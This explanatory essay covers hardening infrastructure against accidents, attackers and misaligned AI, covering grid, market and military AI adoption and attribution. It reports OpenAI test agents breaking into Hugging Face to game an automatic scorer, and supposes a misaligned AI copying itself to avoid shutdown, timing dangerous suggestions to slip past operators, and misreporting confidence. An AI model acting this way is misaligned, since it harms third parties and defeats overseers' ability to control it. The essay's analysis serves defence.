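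The following numbers are made up for illustration. Three endpoints would suffer damage of 100, 80 and 60 if an event got through. The probability of an event getting through is 0.5 at each endpoint, so the expected losses are 50, 40 and 30. The defender can reduce these probabilities by a total of 0.4. Accidents are equally likely to strike any of the three endpoints, while an attacker always picks the one with the highest expected loss.

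| How the defender uses the cut of 0.4 | Expected losses at the three endpoints | Average accident | Attack on the best target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 50, 40, 30 | 40 | 50 |
| All on the first endpoint | 10, 40, 30 | 26.7 (down 33%) | 40 (down 20%) |
| Split between the first two | 22.5, 30, 30 | 27.5 (down 31%) | 30 (down 40%) |
| Spread until all three are equal | 28.1, 28.1, 28.1 | 28.1 (down 30%) | 28.1 (down 44%) |

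Putting the whole budget into the first endpoint is best against accidents, because each cut there prevents the most damage, but it wastes most of the budget against an attacker. Once the first endpoint's expected loss falls below 40, the attacker moves to the second, and further cuts at the first no longer reduce the damage. Powell's method gives the allocation in the last row. The first 0.1 of the cut brings the first endpoint level with the second, the next 0.225 brings both down to 30, and the remaining 0.075 lowers all three together.

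*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) derives the same contrast mathematically for a broader class of problems. The best policy against chance concentrates resources where they have the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads them to protect whichever sites are most vulnerable. The paper adds that neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion.

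The best way to harden therefore depends on what share of events are expected to be attacks, though in this example a rough guess is enough. If attacks make up less than about 8% of events, the best option is to put the whole cut into the first endpoint. Between about 8% and 23%, it is to split the cut between the first two, and above that, to equalise all three.

Preparing for the wrong threat also adds much more to the loss when the real threat is an attacker. A defender who prepares for accidents and gets an attacker loses 40 per event instead of 28.1, while one who prepares for an attacker and gets accidents loses 28.1 instead of 26.7.

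Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, found a similar imbalance using estimates of terrorism losses for 47 American urban areas and a real federal budget of $675 million. The attacker in their model may be strategic, able to observe the defences and respond, or non-strategic, with targets that don't depend on the defences, as with accidents. In their main cases, planning for a strategic attacker worked at least as well as planning for a non-strategic one unless the chance of facing a non-strategic attacker was above 73%. When they varied the budget, this threshold stayed above 58%, although they acknowledge that it can drop below 50% in extreme cases. A government that has no idea which kind it faces should therefore usually plan for a strategic attacker.

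These models assume that the attacker strikes once and wants to cause the kind of damage the defender fears. AI could undermine the first assumption by making attacks so easy that attackers don't have to choose between targets. If an attacker in the example could strike all three endpoints at once, the defender would need to minimise the total loss instead of the largest single loss. Concentrating on the first endpoint would then again be slightly better than equalising all three, with a total loss of 80 instead of 84.3.

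Some protections can cover every site at once, so defenders don't have to choose where to spend and an attacker can't escape them by switching sites. Powell also considers border defence and intelligence, which can work this way, and threats that are partly strategic and partly natural, such as disease. Spare transformers are another shared protection because they can go to whichever substation needs them. If the stock is large enough, nobody has to guess in advance which substation an attacker will prefer.

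Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, criticise all-hazards planning for ignoring how terrorists respond to it, but their model also gives a reason to spend more on it. As the number of possible targets grows, an attacker has more alternatives to a hardened one, so hardening individual targets against terrorism becomes less worthwhile, while protection against natural disasters keeps its value. They suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may have been wrong to emphasise terrorism so much more than natural disasters. Displacement is therefore a reason to favour measures that also help with storms and accidents over those that only protect against attackers.

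### Why two barriers may be little better than one

Engineers often protect dangerous equipment with several barriers, so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail. For two barriers,

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

If two barriers each fail once in 100 events and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Adding a second barrier can therefore prevent many accidents with little extra effort.

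Multiplying the two chances understates the risk if one weakness opens both barriers, as in the earlier example of two warning systems fed by one computer. Suppose both barriers depend on the same computer network, and an intruder who has defeated the first has an even chance of defeating the second. The chance of getting past both is then 1 in 200, fifty times higher than if the barriers were independent. Accidents can also defeat both barriers through a shared weakness, as when a flood reaches the main pump and the backup in the same basement. But that happens by chance, and an intruder may spend months looking for such a weakness.

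Even the figure of 1 in 100 may be meaningless when applied to an intruder if it comes from records of equipment faults. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists can research their options before choosing one. The US National Academies raised a similar objection to an official assessment of bioterrorism risk, which used methods from the study of storms and reactor accidents.

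A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shows how an intruder can threaten two barriers at once. Plants like this have ordinary controllers that run the process and a separate safety system that shuts it down in dangerous conditions, such as when the pressure gets too high. A fault in the ordinary controllers shouldn't affect the safety system, so an accident would normally require two unrelated failures. The intruders reached the safety system through the plant's network and installed malicious software, later named Triton by researchers, that could reprogram the safety controllers. Anyone who disabled those controllers and then misused the ordinary ones could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas, although nobody outside the group knows whether that was the plan.

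The safety system shut the plant down before anything worse happened, apparently because the intruders had made a mistake. The system's controllers detected an inconsistency and went into a safe state, as they would after an ordinary fault. The plant had also shut down two months earlier, but staff blamed an equipment problem and restarted it with the intruders still in the network.

So a design meant for accidents protected the plant against an attack, but only because the attackers were careless. More competent attackers might have left the safety system appearing to work normally. The controllers also had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. Like the mechanical stop on a turbine, the key in its locked position would have worked against either a person or a misaligned AI system in control of the network, as long as neither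 could persuade an employee to turn it back.

### How harmful the second choice is

Displacement matters less if the attacker's second choice does less damage than the first. In the budget example, even the defender who put everything into one endpoint reduced the loss from an attack by a fifth. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, give the example of Washington, where security that keeps terrorists away from the White House and the Capitol may force them to settle for a target they value less.

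The same study looked for displacement after 11 September 2001. Enders and Sandler had expected tighter security in rich countries to push terrorism towards poor ones. They found no such shift except in attacks with American casualties. But they did find that attacks, especially those on American targets, had moved from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia. By contrast, *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no support for the idea that protecting targets inside the United States had increased attacks on American targets abroad.

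Neither study can fully separate the effects of security from everything else that changed after 2001. The invasion of Afghanistan gave some groups new reasons to attack Americans, and it put more Americans near them as soldiers, diplomats and contractors moved into the region. The earlier study also had only about two years of data after the 2001 attacks. Together, the two studies suggest that displacement across borders was partial at most, which is better than one would expect from the metal-detector results.

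Hardening can also be less effective than hoped when the attacker keeps the same target. Enders and Sandler note that terrorists may value a target so highly that they attack it despite the added difficulty. In Zhuang and Bier's model, an attacker sometimes responds to better defences with more effort, so the chance of success falls by less than the defender expected. In other cases, the attacker reduces their effort because the attack is no longer worthwhile.

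An attacker's second choice of target can be more harmful than the first. The hijackers of the 1970s wanted publicity and concessions, not as many deaths as possible, and the kidnappings that partly replaced hijackings hurt more people. According to a US National Science Foundation (NSF) account of Sandler's research, when attackers shifted from fortified buildings to people, there may have been fewer incidents, but the human toll was greater. To predict the effect of displacement, a defender needs to know what the attacker wants.

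A misaligned AI system might be trying only to avoid being switched off, not to cause damage. If good security kept it out of a power grid's controls, it might try to rent computers under a false name or copy itself to somebody else's servers. Either would be serious, but neither would black out a city, so hardening the grid would have worked well even if every blocked attack were redirected elsewhere. A system trying to force a government to obey it would be more dangerous, because it could replace a threat to the grid with a threat to something else.

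The worst case would be attackers who want to kill as many people as possible, because they would choose any alternative target for its harm too. In the past, they had fewer alternatives because they lacked the skills. A hijacker could become a kidnapper without much training, but someone who had learned to break into industrial computers could not easily start working with biological viruses. AI makes such a switch easier by supplying some of the missing expertise, though not the practical skill. If a government hardens its power grid and leaves its pandemic defences weak, it may therefore push a few such people towards something worse. Powell's method avoids this by first defending against the attack with the highest expected damage, which for mass killing is more likely to involve a pathogen than a power grid.

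## Efficiency pressure and AI that operates the endpoint itself

The fourth premise of the argument for hardening is that threats come from outside the protected system. This becomes less true each time a utility, a trading firm or an army gives an AI system the authority to operate its equipment, because the AI is already inside and does not have to find a route in, as an outside attacker would.

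### How software takes over a job

*Efficiency pressure* is the pressure to hand work to AI because it is faster or cheaper than people. Suppose the control room staff at a power company decide how to reroute power around failed lines. A neighbouring company buys software that finds a route in seconds, and its outages get shorter. The first company buys the same software, but only to suggest routes. The suggestions are nearly always good, so after a year the staff approve them without redoing the analysis. Approving routes takes fewer people than working them out, so managers stop replacing staff who retire. Eventually the company can't do without the software, although nobody decided to put it in charge.

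Human approval can become less effective even as the software improves. Suppose, for illustration, that one suggestion in 1,000 is dangerous and staff catch 90% of those, so one in 10,000 suggestions is dangerous and gets approved. A later version makes only one dangerous suggestion in 5,000, but staff now see mistakes so rarely that they catch only 20% of them, and the rate of dangerous approvals rises to one in 6,250. A misaligned system could further raise its chance of approval by waiting for a busy night to make a dangerous suggestion.

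*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the beginning of this process at American electricity companies. Suppliers are racing to add AI to their products to show that they are modern. Small utilities have little power to make suppliers change their products, but many expect to buy AI tools despite the risks because they don't want to miss the savings.

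There are signs of the later stages too. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), an industry showcase of an AI assistant for control rooms, lists the loss of institutional knowledge among the problems operators face. A utility that has lost its experienced staff has more reason to buy such an assistant, which then weakens its incentive to train new staff.

### Power grids: mostly advice so far

CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators said they used AI to plan and manage their equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations, such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice.

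AI has since moved closer to the control room. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the Texas grid operator could use AI to give staff real-time recommendations, helping them decide faster at critical moments. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a tool from an American national laboratory that helps operators with alarms, using an AI model that runs on the utility's own computers. In 2025, California's grid operator was piloting an AI assistant for managing outages. The supplier's own account, OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes a system of several AI agents there as already in production, with human operators keeping the final authority.

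The calculations for *dispatch*, the choice of which power stations run and how much each produces, can be too slow for a fast-changing grid. Stewart and colleagues report that engineers have trained neural networks to approximate the answers in nearly real time. In some designs, a separate program based on the physics of the grid checks each proposed action before it takes effect. Utilities are still cautious about letting AI take such actions alone, but a few systems act automatically. One at Entergy Louisiana uses data from smart meters to detect problems, reroute power and isolate faults. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages.

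Even a system that only advises can cause harm if operators see the grid mainly through it. If an alarm tool wrongly ranks an important alarm below fifty trivial ones, the operator keeps full authority but sees no reason to act. This resembles the nuclear warning problem, in which a president could control the final decision but have no independent evidence on which to base it.

AI can also use up the slack that operators would need if it failed. According to CSIS, congested power lines cost the United States more than $20 billion a year, because operators have to run expensive standby stations when cheaper power can't get through. Operators traditionally give each line a fixed, cautious limit, but AI can use detailed weather data to raise the limit when wind cools the line. Suppose a line's fixed limit is 1,000 MW and the software raises it to 1,200 MW on a windy day. If the software fails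 while the line is carrying 1,150 MW, operators who go back to the old limit have to quickly find 150 MW from elsewhere. Switching the software off becomes harder as a region comes to depend on the extra capacity.

The most detailed official advice on these dangers is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with other American agencies and agencies from six allied countries. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They expect utilities to use simpler predictive models near the equipment and language models mostly on business networks. They recommend involving a person wherever AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. When the AI's results fall below a set standard, they recommend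 that the plant return to ordinary automation or manual control.

The agencies also prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. Some new industrial devices come with built-in AI and may need the internet to work, so the agencies advise buyers to insist on being able to switch those features off. All of this advice is voluntary.

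Officials in at least two American states are still trying to find out how much AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. After that, the companies must report twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) quotes an official who called the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure a "new risk category". WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general asked for a similar review in October because the extent of utilities' AI use there isn't public.

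### Markets: many traders, similar software

Financial firms adopted AI earlier. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms were using it. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Almost half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. The survey predates the widespread use of AI agents, so the share of autonomous uses may well be higher now.

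The International Monetary Fund found in 2024 that AI-run investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed funds of the same type took more than a year. Fast trading is often harmless and can make markets more efficient. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, warned the same year that widespread use of similar models and data could lead firms to trade in the same direction at the same time, and that many firms depended on the same few suppliers.

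In 2025, the Bank of England described a danger closer to misalignment. A trading system might learn that it profits more when markets are under stress, then act to make stress more likely without being told to.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann explain how AI could speed up a run without any system malfunctioning. In a crisis, each bank or fund has to decide whether to keep its investments or sell before others do. The crisis can pass if most of them keep their investments, but if most sell, whoever sells last loses most. The best choice therefore depends on what the others will do, and AI is good at working that out quickly.

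Suppose a fund would lose 5% of its money by selling now. If it holds its investments, it loses nothing if other funds hold theirs, but 30% if they sell. Selling is the better choice once the fund thinks the chance of the others selling is more than one in six (5 divided by 30). Human managers would reach that point at different times over several days, which would give a central bank time to lend money and calm them. Similar AI systems reading the same data might all reach it within minutes, and each would be right to expect the others to sell.

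Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. They also recognise that AI might calm a market by correctly judging that a shock isn't serious. They therefore expect fewer small disturbances but more severe crises. Their recommendations include emergency lending that starts automatically and AI systems that let the authorities communicate directly with private firms' AI.

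The trading halts described earlier would stop sales on an exchange during such a run, but they wouldn't make banks lend to each other or stop depositors from withdrawing their money. Keeping intruders out wouldn't help either, because every order would come from a firm entitled to send it.

### Military command: speed as policy

The pressure is most open in the American armed forces. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, argued in an AI strategy that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. The strategy set a goal of making the newest AI models available to the military within 30 days of public release. That leaves little time to learn how a model behaves before soldiers begin to depend on it.

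The Pentagon was by then in a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models it used on classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use and said a private company should not decide how the military operates. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

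The United States began attacking Iran the next day. The *Wall Street Journal* and other newspapers reported that the military was still using Claude, including to help analyse intelligence and identify targets. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI tools were doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He also said that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. That is a meaningful limit, but a commander who receives hundreds of suggested targets has less time to examine each one, and the promises of human control described earlier don't include a minimum time for doing so.

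Nobody is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, tested how three models would behave if they had it. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an action and chose its real one, which could be different, so it could bluff. The choices ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Simulated accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

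At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose an option that meant giving ground. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end, but became much more aggressive as a known deadline approached. A few tests without a deadline would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

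An earlier experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024 used older models and a different design. In each simulation, eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated to some extent, sometimes suddenly, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. The model that used them most often had not had the usual safety training.

Both experiments are better evidence that models can escalate unpredictably than that they would start a war. The models had no real population to lose, and the designers chose the available actions. Payne's 21 games are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. The games also don't show whether people would have been more cautious under the same instructions. An officer could reject a model's advice, although efficiency pressure makes that less likely over time.

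### Is adoption in dangerous work slow?

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as to assess criminals or insurance customers, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Failures like this make buyers and regulators careful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to discourage organisations from giving up too much control to AI, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable.

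Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slow still fits most grid control in 2026. Operators generally keep the final decision, and CSIS found that even the most mature uses of AI had not spread widely across the American grid. The claim fits advisory uses less well, since California moved quickly from a pilot to production. Where regulators have only just asked companies to list their AI uses, nobody outside the companies can say how fast adoption has been. The Pentagon's 30-day goal calls for fast adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.

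Market pressure discourages frequent mistakes much better than rare disasters. Suppose an AI system saves a utility $5 million a year but adds a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a blackout that would cost society $10 billion. The utility would go bankrupt after paying $500 million of that, so its expected loss is $0.5 million a year and it comes out $4.5 million ahead. Society as a whole loses $5 million a year on average. The chance of going 50 years without such a blackout is 95%, and by then people would consider the system proven. The safety regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could correct this, but only if regulators can estimate the risk before a disaster happens.

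Refusing AI has risks too. Tired operators make mistakes, and a broken power line that nobody notices in dry weather can start a deadly fire. Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of both using AI and refusing it.

| Use on the grid | If the AI fails or somebody manipulates it | If the utility does without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
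| Controlling the grid autonomously | Highest | Moderate |

These ratings are the judgements of four researchers, who warn that the results depend on how a utility uses the system. But the pattern makes sense, because a utility that rejects AI for finding faults may take longer to discover dangerous ones, while a wrong answer from the AI usually just sends a repair crew to the wrong place. If the AI controls the grid autonomously, a wrong answer can disconnect part of it before anybody has checked. The ratings therefore support using AI to find faults well before letting it control the grid.

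### What still limits an authorised operator

Firewalls, passwords and coded locks mostly check whether a command comes from somebody with permission to give it. An AI system with an operator's permissions passes those checks, which weakens protection against all three causes of harm. The system might accidentally invent a false reading and act on it. An attacker might hide instructions in data that the system reads, and so use its permissions without stealing a password. Or the system might pursue a goal of its own.

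The remaining protections limit what any operator, human or AI, can do. Physical limits, such as the mechanical stop on a turbine, are the most reliable, but they can't prevent a blackout caused by many commands that are each safe for the machine receiving them.

An *independent safety system*, like the one at the Saudi petrochemical plant, stays independent only if the AI can't change its settings or supply its data. Stewart and colleagues recommend that control return to people or simple rules when an AI system's output is out of bounds or the system reports low confidence. The bounds check works whatever caused the bad output, as long as something other than the AI does the checking. The confidence check helps with unintentional errors, but a misaligned system could report high confidence.

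*Narrow permissions* let an AI system do only what its task requires. A system that predicts equipment failures needs to read sensor data but doesn't need to open a circuit breaker. One that adjusts power stations might be allowed to change output by at most 50 MW at a time. That limit isn't enough by itself, because 40 such changes could remove 2 GW, as much as in the earlier example of a sudden loss of supply. A person or separate program also has to enforce a limit on the total change within an hour. CISA recommends recording the AI's actions under its own identity, so that staff can distinguish them from actions by people and other software.

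The last protection is *rehearsed manual operation*, in which staff regularly practise running the system without AI. Stewart and colleagues compare a safe handover to an aircraft's autopilot, which returns control to the pilots in difficult conditions. Such a handover can fail, as it did in 2009 when ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, put the aircraft into a stall and didn't recover, and all 228 people on board died. A handover is most likely when conditions are worst, and the people taking over may not have done the job for months.

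CISA therefore advises utilities to maintain manual skills and to train staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or the sound and vibration of a machine. A utility could go further and run part of its grid without AI for one day each year, when demand is low. It would have to pay for more staff and spare capacity than it needs with the AI, which would reduce the savings that made the AI attractive. But without practice, managers can't know whether switching the AI off would end an emergency or make it worse. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace its AI, and an organisation that needs that long can't rely on switching its AI off in a crisis.

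## Attribution: what responders need to know about the cause

The fifth premise of the argument for hardening is that people can respond to a disaster and recover from it without knowing its cause, as they often have. Developers made COVID-19 vaccines while people disputed the virus's origin, and Spanish operators restored power in 2025 while some people still suspected a cyberattack. But "the cause" can mean several things, and responders may badly need to know one of them even when they can do without another.

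### Which machine, who, for whom, and on purpose?

Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The commands come from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, has taken over her machine. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose head recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence. The friend mentioned that he was having problems with something at the San Francisco facility.

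Lin points out that a victim could attribute this attack to a machine, to the person who carried it out or to whoever is ultimately responsible, and that which one they need to identify depends on what they want to do. A technician who wants to cut off the attack only has to find Karen's computer, but a prosecutor has to identify George. A president considering sanctions needs to know whether the Russian officer asked for the attack, which the dinner doesn't prove.

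Investigators also have to establish whether anyone intended the harm, since a bug or a typing mistake can also cause it. AI agents make this harder because a model may be operating the computer, and every step of an attack can be purposeful even if no human wanted it.

| Question | Possible answers | What the answer allows |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Karen's computer; a faulty router | Disconnecting it |
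| Which person or model? | George; one version of an AI model | Arresting the person; shutting down the model |
| Which organisation or state? | A crime group, a government, an AI developer | Lawsuits, sanctions, retaliation or a request for help |
| Did anyone intend it? | An order, a mistake, a model pursuing its own goal | Choosing between punishment and repair |

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution is "a matter of degree" rather than something investigators either achieve or fail to achieve. They separate how an attack worked, what kind of operation it was, and who did it and why. Uncertainty usually grows in that order, because a break-in leaves traces on computers, while investigators have to infer a political motive. Some crimes are an exception, because money is an easier motive to recognise. They also note that the effort people put into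 an investigation depends on the damage, so a company may not trace an intrusion that seems to have done no harm.

Uncertainty adds up when a response depends on several answers about the cause. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that investigators are 95% sure which machine sent the commands. If they are right, they have an 80% chance of being right about the person, then 80% for the state behind that person and 75% for its intent, with each figure assuming that the earlier answers are right. The chance that all four answers are right is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or about 46%. Disconnecting the machine would therefore be the right decision 95% of the time, but retaliating against the state for a deliberate attack would be justified less than half the time.

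### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a natural test of the fifth premise, because Hugging Face had to respond before anyone knew whose agents they were. The agents broke into its servers on Saturday 11 July and spread to several groups of machines over the weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had already closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

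Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then switched to a model with public weights that it could run on its own computers.

By 16 July, Hugging Face therefore had a good account of how the attack worked. It knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model was involved. It suggested that the attacker had either got around a commercial model's safeguards or used a public model that had none. Both guesses were wrong, and both assumed that somebody was misusing AI.

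OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents were behind the break-in. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's own network led its staff to investigate a test of its models' hacking skills. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that the agents were its own.

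| What Hugging Face did without knowing whose agents they were | What became possible once OpenAI knew |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaws and rebuilt its machines | Stopping the tests in which the agents were running |
| Replaced stolen credentials | Shutting down the model and locking away its weights |
| Told its users to replace theirs as a precaution | Warning the owners of other accounts the agents had used |
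| Checked that nobody had tampered with its public models | Finding out which training had encouraged the behaviour, and changing it |
| Reported the intrusion to law enforcement | Legal demands on a named company |

In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

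Everything in the left-hand column was worth doing, and it got the agents out of Hugging Face. So the fifth premise holds for the victim's own recovery. But Hugging Face's repairs couldn't protect anyone else, because the agents were still running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents attacked OpenAI's internal network from 13 to 19 July and gained full control of a group of research machines.

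Even OpenAI, which had built the model, took time to find every copy. It had shut down the work involving that family of models by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more saved version from the same family and shut that down too.

OpenAI had already tried repairing the damage without dealing with its cause. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the same hacking test but decided to let it continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet. Staff knew which machines and test were involved, but the leaders handling the response didn't yet understand that agents meant to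 work separately were cooperating.

The motive took longest to establish, as Rid and Buchanan would expect. In July OpenAI believed that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Five weeks later the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a different explanation after reading about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents could already produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI found that its scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

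Guarding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason for attacking. Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the problem, since 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI now plans to reward models in training for stopping safely when they can't do a task.

The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, an advantage they rarely have with human attackers. Such records can be incomplete, and only OpenAI had them. Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs what the agents were trying to do.

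### Poland: agreement on the country, not on the group

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites. They also tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, says that the wind and solar sites lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and that security software at the heating plant blocked the destructive program.

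In August the team disclosed an attack on another plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the attackers shut down a steam turbine there, and how staff reacted quickly enough to keep the homes heated.

The staff didn't need to know who the attackers were, and experts still disagree about that. CERT Polska traced the servers and routers behind the December attacks to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspected link between this group and the FSB, Russia's security service. Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, instead named Sandworm with moderate confidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia’s Sandworm* describes Sandworm as probably part of Russian military intelligence.

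The two sides emphasized different evidence. ESET relied on the destructive software and the attackers' methods. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* reports that CERT Polska also saw some resemblance to Sandworm's tools but considered it too weak to support a firm conclusion. Poland's secret services had not identified a suspect, according to European Interest's *In 2025, Poland saw a rise in cyberattacks*.

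Investigators in this case disagreed about which group was responsible but agreed that the evidence pointed to Russia, so the political question was easier to answer than the question of which group did it. A government can decide whether to blame Moscow without resolving that disagreement, but a prosecutor has to resolve it to name individual officers. The 46% example is therefore too pessimistic for cases where independent evidence points to a state, because investigators don't always have to identify the person first.

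For other energy companies, it was more useful to know how the attackers had got in. CERT Polska took more than three months to work this out for the smaller plant. Part of the explanation was a misconfigured private network, and the team's enquiries suggested that the same mistake was common in Poland. The plant recovered from its outage quickly, but until the investigation ended, other companies had no reason to check for that weakness.

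### The American outages of November 2026

At 3:36 p.m. on Friday 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide after a communications failure affected all its regional control centres. CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* reports that 3,500 flights were in the air then. Keeping other aircraft on the ground made sense whether the cause was a hacker, a broken cable or an AI system. It was still disruptive, since airlines cancelled about 9,000 flights that day.

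While FAA technicians looked for the fault, intelligence agencies searched for signs of an attack and found none. When asked whether a new AI tool for air traffic controllers could be responsible, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he couldn't rule anything out, according to Republic World's *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop Across US Airports After Communication Outage*.

Flights resumed after about four hours, once engineers had identified the problem. The transport secretary said the next day that a router had begun flooding the network with connection attempts while a contractor was replacing old cables. Officials still couldn't fully explain the failure. To restart safely, responders had needed to know which equipment was malfunctioning, but not exactly why.

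Several large companies had outages in the same week. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* lists 13 affected services, including banks and an airline. Nine of the organisations confirmed a fault, and none of those nine blamed hackers. Even so, online posts predicted a national internet shutdown, and some shoppers bought emergency supplies. People may act on a false explanation if they don't get a credible one quickly, so responders sometimes have to investigate the cause just to keep order.

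### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Identifying the culprit matters much more when the response involves other countries. RAND tested this in Robot Insurgency, an exercise from the same series as Viral Uplift. It ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Fifty people took part, about a third of them current or former government officials. Each group spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

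At the start, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computers worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goal.

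The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Preferred response | Part played by China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Partner, if possible |
| Uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Vital partner |

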